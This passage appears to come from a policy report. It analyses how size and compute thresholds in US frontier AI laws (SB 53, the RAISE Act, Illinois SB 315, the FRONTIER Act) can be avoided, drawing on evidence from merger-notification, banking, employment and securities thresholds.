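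Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in part that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked for the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote, and SB 53 was meant to put its recommendations into law.

In early July 2025, SB 53 had only the compute test. The committee then added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, and the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists this increase among several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. Newsom signed the bill that month, although the expert report had advised against general tests of company size. He had complained that SB 1047 covered too few models, but SB 53 imposes its main duties on fewer developers than SB 1047 would have.

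The September changes also removed a way to correct the numbers. The July version would have let the state's attorney general rewrite the definition of a covered developer every year, after considering whether developers could tell before training that the law applied to them, whether the test was simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. But only the legislature could have extended the definition to developers with fewer resources or well behind the frontier. Under the final law, the Department of Technology sends the legislature yearly recommendations from 2027, and only the legislature can act on them.

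New York made a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing overall and over $5 million on at least one frontier model. The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Illinois followed with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers.

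### What each tier must do

The three laws call anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that also meets the revenue test is a "large frontier developer".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Over 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Company test | Over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
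| Look-back period | Previous calendar year | The same | The same |
| Affiliates' revenue | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Who can change the numbers | Legislature, with yearly official advice | Legislature | Legislature |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Every frontier developer | Basic report on each new model; serious incidents within 15 days | Basic report; incidents within 72 hours | Basic report; incidents within 72 hours |
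| Large frontier developers also | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus filings on ownership | Framework, summaries and filings, plus a yearly audit |

Only the framework involves a risk assessment. In it, a large frontier developer sets thresholds for model abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and explains how it tests its models against them and what it does about the results. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow its framework, but the states set no standard for the tests. California's committee says the bill makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess these risks. Any argument about whether a company kept to its framework therefore depends on wording the company chose.

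The other duties are mostly disclosure. The basic report gives a contact address and the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, so a developer could complete it without testing the model. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. In California and New York they also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. New York's ownership filings must name anyone who holds 5 per cent or more of a privately held developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois also requires an audit of whether the developer has complied with the law.

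The revenue test therefore determines whether a developer of a very large model must do a risk assessment. A developer with $499 million in revenue can release such a model with only the basic report.

### Three companies

Suppose a laboratory has raised several billion dollars from investors and sells nothing. It spends $250 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer in all three states, but because it has no revenue, it needs no framework or risk assessment. If it keeps the model for its own research, it doesn't have to produce the basic report either, because that duty begins with deployment. It would still have to report a serious incident. Under SB 1047 or New York's first version, the $250 million alone would have subjected it to the full set of duties.

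The second company had revenue of $300 million in 2026, and its revenue for 2027 passes $500 million on 20 March. The states use revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2028 and can release new models for nine months with only basic reports. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days to hire an auditor, so the company has until the end of March 2028, a year after its revenue passed $500 million.

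The delay lets a company know on 1 January which duties it will have for the whole year, but it also gives the company a reason to postpone revenue. If it expects $505 million for the year, it could deliver a $6 million contract in January instead of December, report $499 million and stay in the lower tier for another twelve months. Turning customers away would make much less sense. At a profit margin of 60 per cent, giving up $5 million in sales costs $3 million in profit. If the upper tier's duties also cost $3 million a year, turning customers away pays only for companies that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $505 million.

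If a laboratory with $20 million in revenue belongs to a retail group with $40 billion, the group's revenue counts, and the laboratory is a large frontier developer from the first model it trains with more than 10^26 operations. Moving the laboratory into a separate subsidiary would not change this, because the aggregation rule depends on control. If the group paid most of the laboratory's bills but held only a minority stake without control, only the laboratory's own $20 million would count.

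A large group could also avoid building its own model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article critical of the bill, notes that about 9,100 US companies have sales above $500 million and argues that any of them can escape by licensing someone else's model and customising it. That may be too confident, because the law's count of computing power includes "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning. A reader of the newsletter asked why a company that fine-tunes a model shouldn't have to count both. On that reading, a bank that adds 10^23 operations to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 becomes a large frontier developer. The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading, because it refers to computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The EU's one-third rule has its own gaps, but it gives such a bank a numerical threshold.

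### New York drops the distillation clause

New York first defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or any model that a developer produced by distillation from one of those. The 2026 amendment removed the cost test and the distillation provision.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a student model using 8 × 10^24. At the prices above, training the student costs about $11 million. Under the first version, the student was a frontier model because it was distilled from one. Now only the student's own compute counts, and that is 8 per cent of the threshold.

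A developer that makes a student from its own teacher still needs a framework for the teacher. But the framework has to cover only frontier models, so the developer can sell the student without assessing it or reporting on it. A company that has never trained a frontier model, and makes a student by buying answers from another company's teacher, now has no duties, not even to report a serious incident. The first version would have imposed the full duties on that company once its total spending passed $100 million, though it too would have left a small firm with one cheap student outside the main duties.

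As Cooley describes the clause, it set no minimum ability, so it could have covered a distilled model that only corrects spelling. It would also have been hard to apply to a model trained on text from the web, much of which other models wrote. These were reasons to drop it, but New York seems to have done so mainly to match California. The state could have kept the clause only for student models that score close to their teachers on standard tests, which would have excluded the spelling corrector.

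### The FRONTIER Act: spending over three years

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would replace the single revenue threshold with combined tests of revenue and AI spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the 10^26 compute threshold and creates three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below.

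| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of internal risks |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

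The top tier goes further than any state law. The Illinois law has an auditor check whether a developer has complied, while the federal assessor would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

The bill adds up the figures on the first day of every month. Moving a contract from December to January therefore gains little, because the contract would count a month later and then stay in the total for three years. However, the long window makes the test slow to respond when spending rises. If a laboratory has spent $20 million a month for three years and then triples that to $60 million, its total starts at $720 million, rises by $40 million a month and reaches $1 billion after seven months. A test based on the latest month's rate of spending would have reflected the change immediately.

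Spending is a better guide than revenue to which companies are working at the frontier, and a spending test excludes banks and retailers that do little AI development. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defends it in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, saying it focuses on the few companies with the most powerful models and spares startups.

But the laboratory with no revenue still escapes the upper tiers, even if it spends $3 billion in three years, because those tiers cover only developers that meet both tests. It would remain an ordinary frontier developer, which must publish a report on each model it deploys. That report has to include any risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but this laboratory would have no duty to write a framework. The June draft was weaker still. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it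 required more than $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all.

Whether a laboratory meets the revenue test might depend on whether interest counts, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". A laboratory that keeps $3 billion in the bank at 4 per cent earns $120 million a year in interest, far more than the $50 million the middle tier requires over three years. Tax rules often count interest in gross receipts, but company accounts usually show it separately from sales revenue. If Congress wants to cover such a laboratory, deleting the revenue test from the middle tier would be simpler than settling whether interest counts.

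#### Gaps in the new definitions

A laboratory could also lower its total under the spending test by reclassifying costs. The test covers money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but doesn't mention the cost of running finished models for customers, which often happens on the same chips. A laboratory that spends $1.1 billion on computing and $100 million on research staff has a total of $1.2 billion, but if it can attribute a fifth of the computing to running models for customers, the total falls to $980 million. Usage logs could show whether that share was accurate, but only the middle tier comes with an auditor who might read them.

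The federal text's definition of an affiliate also has a gap. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", whereas California's law covers companies under common control "directly or indirectly". Under a literal reading of the federal text, a laboratory that the retail group owns directly isn't the group's affiliate, but it becomes one if the group places a holding company between them. This looks like a drafting mistake that adding two words would fix, since the sponsors plainly meant to count the whole group.

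The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a more deliberate choice. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would review them at least every two years and decide whether an increase was justified. The official would have to aim for thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency usually means that a given ability takes less computing power and less money, which is a reason to lower a threshold, but the official would have no power to do so.

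States might not be able to fill the gap either. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. As a backstop, the commerce secretary could suspend work on any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. But the secretary would first need evidence, and only the very large developers would have the outside assessors who must report such a danger.

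The table shows how the tests apply to the three companies if the growing company has already spent $2 billion on AI, the retail group has spent $1.5 billion, and Congress corrects the definition of an affiliate.

| Test | Laboratory with no revenue | Company passing $500 million in March 2027 | Laboratory owned by a retail group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first version | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
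| The three state laws now | Lower tier | Lower tier until January 2028 | Upper tier |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Middle tier, already before March | Middle tier |

#### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, had been pushing for the committee to consider it that month and wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. There is no sign of later progress on the FRONTIER Act. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse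 and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Regulating the company or the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, makes the main argument for regulating at the company level. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulators identify the large companies that develop the most powerful AI and supervise how they work, instead of attaching duties to each model above a threshold. They suggest tests such as a company's total spending on AI research and development.

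They argue partly that a company can create danger by guarding its models badly or by giving an unreleased model too much freedom inside its own systems, and that the size of a training run reveals neither. They also think thresholds for models go out of date quickly. A rule for companies avoids some of the disputes that these thresholds cause. The distilled student would come under supervision whenever its developer did, so nobody would have to decide whether it was a separate model.

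The obvious objection to a company test is that a small company can produce a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, also use DeepSeek to criticize the compute threshold. They write that its models at the time fell below 10^26, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable American models. Defenders of a company test can answer that the first developer to reach a new and dangerous ability will probably have spent heavily. That is likely, but it becomes less reassuring as the ability gets cheaper to copy.

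Spending thresholds also go out of date. If training methods become ten times more efficient, a laboratory can do for $100 million what once took $1 billion. A company can also redraw its own boundaries more easily than those of a training run. For example, a corporate group could sell a majority of its laboratory to friendly investors and keep buying its models under a long contract.

*Out of Control* argues against the revenue threshold on the grounds that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The paper expects the threshold to discourage companies from growing past it, and notes that the legislature itself found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. However, it does not support wider coverage, because it argues that the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size.

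He also gives the best defence of the revenue threshold, which is that compliance is expensive and requiring every developer to pay for it would protect large companies from new competitors. This is a good reason to help small developers with the cost, but a weaker reason to exempt a laboratory that can afford a $250 million training run, since a risk assessment would add little to that bill. For such a laboratory, the $100 million cost test in SB 1047 measured ability to pay better than revenue does.

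The state laws require an assessment only when a model exceeds 10^26 operations and its developer is large, which covers fewer models than requiring either condition alone. A large company's capable distilled model is exempt if it falls below the compute threshold, and so is an enormous model from a laboratory with little revenue. Joining the tests with "or" would cover both, but with a general revenue test it would also cover thousands of companies unrelated to AI. An "or" works only if the company test measures AI activity, as the federal bill's spending test does. Congress could then require a framework from any developer that had trained a model above 10^26 operations and had either spent $1 billion or earned $500 million.

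### Avoidance so far

There is no public evidence yet that a developer has held down its revenue, rearranged its ownership or kept a model below 10^26 operations to avoid these laws. It is too early to conclude much from that, because California's law has applied for less than a year and the other two have not taken effect. Few developers have exceeded 10^26 operations, and the best-known ones earn many times $500 million.

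Those companies have mostly welcomed the rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. But OpenAI can't realistically get below either threshold, so its support is little evidence of how a laboratory with $480 million in revenue would behave.

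The 2026 accounts of laboratories close to the revenue threshold are worth watching because they determine which developers count as large when the New York and Illinois laws begin in January 2027. Weak sales in December followed by an unusually strong January would hint that a laboratory delayed sales to stay under the threshold, though a contract that closed late would produce the same pattern. Most laboratories near the threshold are also private companies that don't publish their accounts. The new ownership filings could expose a group that controls a laboratory through a chain of companies, but only developers that already accept that they are large have to file them.

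## Merger, bank and employer size thresholds

Older laws provide much better evidence than the AI laws about how companies respond to size thresholds. Competition, banking, employment and securities law have applied such thresholds to thousands of companies for decades, and economists have studied what happened above and below each threshold.

### Mergers that no longer needed a notice

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They must then wait, normally up to 30 days, while the agencies assess whether the merger would harm competition. Before the Act, rivals often merged quietly and hoped their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed.

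In 2026, companies must notify the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of a deal worth more than $133.9 million if they are also large enough. One company normally needs $267.8 million in total assets or annual sales, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces Increased Reporting Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The other needs a tenth of that, according to the law firm Akerman, and deals worth more than $535.5 million require a notice whatever the companies' size.

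The best evidence on this trigger comes from 2001, when Congress raised the deal threshold from $10–15 million to $50 million and the number of notices fell by 70 per cent. The agencies could still challenge any merger they considered harmful, so the change affected only which mergers they were told about in advance.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares mergers that the change newly exempted with larger ones that still required notice. Within each group, it compares mergers between competitors with all other mergers. A boom or a recession would affect all four sets of deals, but less scrutiny should mainly encourage mergers between competitors in the newly exempt group. Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group but not among the larger deals. Wollmann's *Online Appendix* (2018) estimates that the change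 led to 324 additional mergers between competitors a year. The companies bought had average revenue of about $15 million, so over ten years these mergers affected roughly $50 billion of output. Leaving out software companies, or all deals above $150 million, barely changed the result.

These companies made deals that they probably would not have attempted if the agencies had been certain to look at them. They didn't split, relabel or shrink anything to do so. A threshold can therefore change behaviour far below it, where a search for bunching would find nothing.

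Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the change increased merger activity but does not accept that it did harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, and such codes are far broader than real markets. Two funeral homes 1,000 miles apart, for example, share a code but don't compete. Stapp cites a study of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s. In 52 of them, the industry was at least 100 times as large as the affected market. The agencies also blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 after it, too few to show whether harmful deals were getting through.

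Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers much of this objection. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so the market is local and easy to define. Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality. The study followed about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017, about half of which required a notice. When a notified deal would have left a town with hardly any competition, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90 per cent of cases. It almost never did so for equally damaging deals that were exempt from notice. After these exempt deals, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent, and the share who went into hospital rose by 4 points from 64 per cent.

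Wollmann estimates that a duty to notify every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the agencies $10 million. The $10 million excludes what the companies would have spent on filings. Dialysis is also an extreme case, with tiny markets and very sick customers. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, another study of the 2001 change, found that the effects of the change differed sharply between manufacturing and service industries, which is a reason not to apply the dialysis figures to other fields.

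### Deals just below the line

Wollmann did not look for bunching at $50 million, partly because people tend to choose round numbers anyway. His data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only 31 in the four narrow price bands closest to it. But since 2005 the threshold has risen with national income each year, to figures such as $126.4 million and $133.9 million, which people would have no other reason to choose.

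John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart used this movement to study US deals from 2001 to 2019, and they summarise the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021). They found more deals than expected priced just below the threshold, and the cluster moved with the threshold each year. There was no cluster at the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which never need a notice. The excess was about 40 per cent, according to the abstract of the paper, which has the same title. If 100 deals would have fallen in that band anyway, there were 140, so more than two-thirds of the deals in the band had nothing to do with the threshold, though the method can't identify which ones.

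The parties seem to have used contract terms to get the price down. Deals just below the threshold more often included earnouts, later payments that depend on how the business performs, which leave room for judgement about what a deal is worth today. The buyers paid lower premiums but more often kept the target's chief executive and extended its directors' insurance, so some of the value may have moved from the price to other parts of the deal. Afterwards, competitors' share prices rose, and so did the retail prices of products that the buyer and its competitors both sold, as one would expect if competition had weakened.

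That study can only include deals with a known price, but *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023) found no published value for 60 per cent of the over 123,000 mergers it examined. The numbers of deals with and without published values rose and fell together until 2001. By 2011, the number without had grown by nearly half relative to the number with. Lawyers had been warning clients that an announcement could alert the agencies to a merger the parties didn't have to report.

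Wollmann recovered some of the missing prices from annual accounts, in which listed companies must report their total cash spending on acquisitions. If a company spent $60 million in a year on two businesses and announced a price of $25 million for one, the other cost $35 million. Most of the missing prices were between $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have required a notice for many of these deals. Exempt mergers between competitors from 2001 to 2011 affected $273 billion of output counting only deals with published values, and $658 billion counting the others too. The larger figure assumes that the deals he could not price resemble those he could.

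Exempt mergers may also do damage when nobody has adjusted the price to avoid review. Aggarwal and Baxamusa's *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* examines purchases of listed companies, whose share prices leave little room to manipulate the purchase price. After deals that escaped review, the buyers and their competitors spent less on research and obtained fewer patents than after other deals. Small deals differ from large ones in many ways, so the missing review may not be the only reason. A rule that only stopped companies from adjusting prices would not affect these mergers.

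### What five technology companies didn't report

In 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to describe the purchases they had made over the previous ten years without reporting them. FTC staff found 616 such deals worth at least $1 million, excluding hirings and patent purchases, and published the results in 2021.

Of these, 94 were above the deal threshold but had not been reported, for instance because an exemption applied or the target was too small. The staff then checked whether the companies had kept other deals below the threshold by leaving items out of the price. Counting the debts the buyer took over would have put 3 more deals above the threshold, and counting deferred and conditional payments to founders and key employees would have added 9. Together, these are at most 12 of the 522 deals below the threshold, or about 2 per cent.

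Most of the deals were small, with 65 per cent worth less than $25 million, so a stricter definition of price would have caught few of them. The companies may well have removed future competitors by buying many small firms one at a time, and the HSR rules don't add up a buyer's purchases of unrelated companies. The study doesn't show how many of the purchases reduced competition. It relied on a special power to demand records, which lets regulators study cases that never trigger a filing.

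### Looking through the paperwork

US merger law has a general rule against avoidance, Rule 801.90. *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding the notice requirement, and to apply the law to the substance of the deal.

The law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reviews the few cases brought so far. In the 1980s, some investors secretly built up a stake by having an investment bank buy part of it and agree to transfer the shares to them later. Neither holding exceeded the limit on its own, but the combined stake did. The Justice Department treated the bank as the investors' agent and sued. The investors settled, including Donald Trump, who agreed to pay $750,000.

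In 2016 Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical equipment business before its financial year ended on 31 March. According to the FTC, Toshiba and Canon had admitted that the merger review periods left too little time for an ordinary purchase. Canon instead paid $6.1 billion in March for a single non-voting share and options on the rest, while a company created for the purpose held the voting shares. Canon filed its merger notice later and exercised the options in December. Each company paid a $2.5 million penalty, and the two penalties together were less than a tenth of one per cent of the price.

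Canon and Toshiba's structure had a legitimate business purpose, but FTC staff later explained why that wasn't a defence. Their test is whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the notice, as Toshiba's did. A structure chosen to save tax would pass, even if it happened to make a notice unnecessary.

It is less clear whether companies may agree on a price just below the threshold. Wollmann calls this "explicitly forbidden" in an appendix. The law firm HSF Kramer considers it lawful whatever the motive, because the buyer has actually paid less than the threshold. The firm's reading fits the rule better if the buyer pays nothing beyond the stated price, since a deal worth $133 million really is below the threshold. It fits much less well if the seller gets another $5 million through an inflated consulting contract. The extra benefits that Kepler, Naiker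 and Stewart found for the target's managers fall between these two cases.

Special dividends raise the same problem. Suppose a company is worth $140 million, including $10 million in spare cash. If it pays that cash to its owners just before the sale, the buyer pays $130 million and no notice is required. In 2003 the FTC's staff said such dividends could never count as avoidance, but they have since withdrawn that assurance.

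A much larger deal avoided the size test. In December 2025 the chip company Nvidia agreed to pay Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running AI models, about $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and hired Groq's founder and main engineers. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, and hiring people is not an acquisition, so the deal required no notice even though it was about 150 times the threshold. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to escape scrutiny, and gives the price as $17 billion.

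HSF Kramer argues that Rule 801.90 shouldn't apply because Groq still exists, can license its technology to others, and hasn't passed through any intermediate owner. The firm accepts that its answer would change if the seller were an empty shell and the licence exclusive in practice. But the form of the deal isn't decisive under the staff's test. If Nvidia's documents showed that it wanted a licence mainly because a purchase would have taken months to clear, the case would look more like Toshiba's.

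### Illumina and Grail

European merger control relies mainly on the companies' revenue to decide which deals need review, so it can miss the purchase of a valuable company that has none. In 2020 Illumina, the leading maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail, an American developer of blood tests for cancer, for about $7 billion. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal fell below the thresholds of the EU and its member states.

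The European Commission tried to bring the Grail deal under its review through Article 22 of the EU merger regulation, which lets national authorities refer deals to the Commission. It had previously discouraged referrals by countries that had no power to review a deal themselves, but in March 2021 it began to encourage them. France and other countries referred the Grail deal, and the Commission prohibited it in 2022.

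On 3 September 2024, the Court of Justice annulled the decisions to examine the deal, as IEU Monitoring (2024) reported. The Court held that legislators never meant Article 22 to be a "corrective mechanism" for gaps in the thresholds, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina GRAIL ECJ Rules European Commission Lacks Jurisdiction to Review Merger*. The regulation contains a separate procedure for changing the thresholds. Illumina had given up Grail before the ruling.

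A power to call in cases below a threshold therefore has to be in the law from the start. Several EU countries have since given their own authorities this power. Italy used its power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small software company, to the Commission, which cleared it. Germany and Austria had already added tests based on the price of the deal in 2017, since a buyer that pays billions for a company without sales evidently sees value in it. The EU's AI Act includes a power to designate models below its compute threshold. The three state AI laws have no equivalent for a laboratory below their revenue threshold, and after Illumina/Grail a regulator would be unwise to assume that it could act without one.

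### Banks and their asset limits

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tied bank supervision to total assets. Banks with more than $10 billion had to run stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. These tests are among the closest equivalents to an AI risk assessment. Banks with more than $50 billion also faced stricter rules on capital, liquidity and risk management.

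Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson compared banks near these limits with banks further away, before and after the Act, and reported in 2018 that banks just below a limit had slowed their growth. Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the resulting distortion in the distribution of bank sizes to estimate what the rules cost. They found the costs substantial but well below what banks had claimed. Some banks instead bought competitors as they approached $10 billion, apparently to become big enough to absorb the extra expense.

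None of this isolates the effect of the stress test, because banks that reached $10 billion also came under a new consumer regulator and a cap on debit card fees that reduced their income. The evidence at $50 billion is thinner because few banks were close to that size at any time.

The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, urged Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold for stricter requirements. Congress did so in 2018, and the Federal Reserve rewrote its rules to match in 2019. Most of the stricter requirements then began at $100 billion or more, averaged over four quarters.

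| Quarter | Assets at the end of the quarter | Average over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | $97 billion | $82 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | $116 billion | $94 billion |
| First quarter of 2021 | $142 billion | $110 billion |

The bank passed $100 billion in assets in late 2020, but its average assets did not pass that level until early 2021, when it already held $142 billion. Transition periods then delayed the duties further, so the bank would have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test in 2024. It collapsed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw most of their deposits within two days.

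In its review that April, the Federal Reserve concluded that the new framework had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision while the bank was growing rapidly. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and 17 per cent short in February 2023. Both estimates are based on the bank behaving as it did, although it would probably have held more liquid assets under stricter rules.

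The threshold wasn't the main reason Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Stress tests in those years focused on recessions with falling rates, so an earlier test might have missed the danger. Supervisors had also seen many of the weaknesses, and the bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, three times the average, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. Yet supervisors had rated its governance "satisfactory" from 2017 to 2021. The bank grew as fast as it could rather than staying just under a limit, and the averaging and transition periods still gave it more than three years between passing $100 billion and its first test.

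### French firms with 49 workers

In France a range of duties begins at 50 employees, including profit-sharing, a works council with its own budget, and a formal plan before larger redundancies. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many with 49 workers as with 50.

"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" (2016) models how French firms would be distributed by size without the duties that begin at 50 employees. It estimates that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and cost the French economy 3.4 per cent of GDP. Most of that loss arises because the model assumes that wages can't fall enough to keep everyone employed. With fully flexible wages, the loss drops to 1.3 per cent. The spike in firms with 49 workers is observed in the data and doesn't depend on this assumption.

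A spike in reported headcounts may also come partly from misreporting. Firms state their number of employees in their tax returns and separately send the authorities a payroll record for each worker. Claire-Lise Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier compared the two kinds of data and found a much weaker cluster in the payroll records. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later also attributed much of the pattern to under-reporting. Part of the gap may be innocent, since the law counts part-time and temporary staff differently from a simple headcount. But if a firm with 53 workers reports 49, it avoids having a works council without cutting any jobs.

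France adopted a longer look-back period in 2019, so many duties now apply only after a firm has met the threshold for five calendar years in a row. A firm that hires its fiftieth worker no longer takes on those duties immediately, which gives it less reason to stop at 49. But it has a new reason to fall below 50 in the fifth year, because one year under the threshold restarts the count. The delay does little harm when the duty is profit-sharing. For a bank that triples in size in two years, it would have been worse than the four-quarter average, because the stricter rules would have applied even later.

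### Staying under $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was a response to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires listed US companies to have an outside auditor check their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Companies with a public float below $75 million never had to have that audit. The float is the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold, measured at the end of the second quarter each year.

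Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman compared small companies before and after the rule, and reported in 2009 that those with a reason to stay below $75 million invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and disclosed more bad news than comparable companies. Each of these can lower the float. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later found that companies bunched below several such limits on float, and estimated that the rules they studied cost a typical listed company about 4 per cent of its market value.

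Weak companies also invest little and publish bad news, so none of these signs alone proves avoidance. Managers don't control the share price, so companies can't stay just under the limit as precisely as in the French case. The evidence is strongest when several signs appear together only among companies close to the limit, and only after the limit took effect.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission made it harder for companies to move in and out of the audit requirement by setting a lower threshold for leaving than for entering. A company whose float had passed $75 million could escape the audit only when its float fell below $50 million, a limit the Commission raised to $60 million in 2020. A company already subject to the audit would therefore still need it after a share buyback that cut its float from $78 million to $74 million. In 2020 the Commission also exempted companies with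 less than $100 million in annual revenue, provided that their float was below $700 million. It was responding to complaints from biotechnology companies, which, like some AI laboratories, can be worth a great deal before they have anything to sell.

### A company that triples every year

The French firms and the American deals cluster because there are thousands of them, and because a firm can stay at 49 workers for years. Only a handful of AI developers have trained a model above 10^26 operations and earn close to $500 million, so estimates such as "40 per cent more than expected" can't be applied to them. How fast a company grows also matters. The table shows how long a steadily growing company has annual revenue between $450 million and $500 million.

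| Growth per year | Time between $450 million and $500 million |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.2 years |
| 20 per cent | 7 months |
| 100 per cent | 8 weeks |
| 200 per cent | 5 weeks |

A company whose revenue triples each year would have to give up most of the next year's sales to stay below the threshold. A laboratory whose growth has stalled near $500 million might still delay a contract, as the French firms delay a hire, but the leading laboratories won't.

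Silicon Valley Bank's case applies much more directly, because the state laws also rely on past figures. A laboratory that earned $480 million in 2027 and then tripled its revenue would earn $1.44 billion in 2028 before it needed a safety framework. A test based on the latest quarter would shorten the delay. A company would count as large as soon as it earned $125 million in three months, and a lower exit limit, like the one for the float, would keep it from losing that status after one weak quarter.

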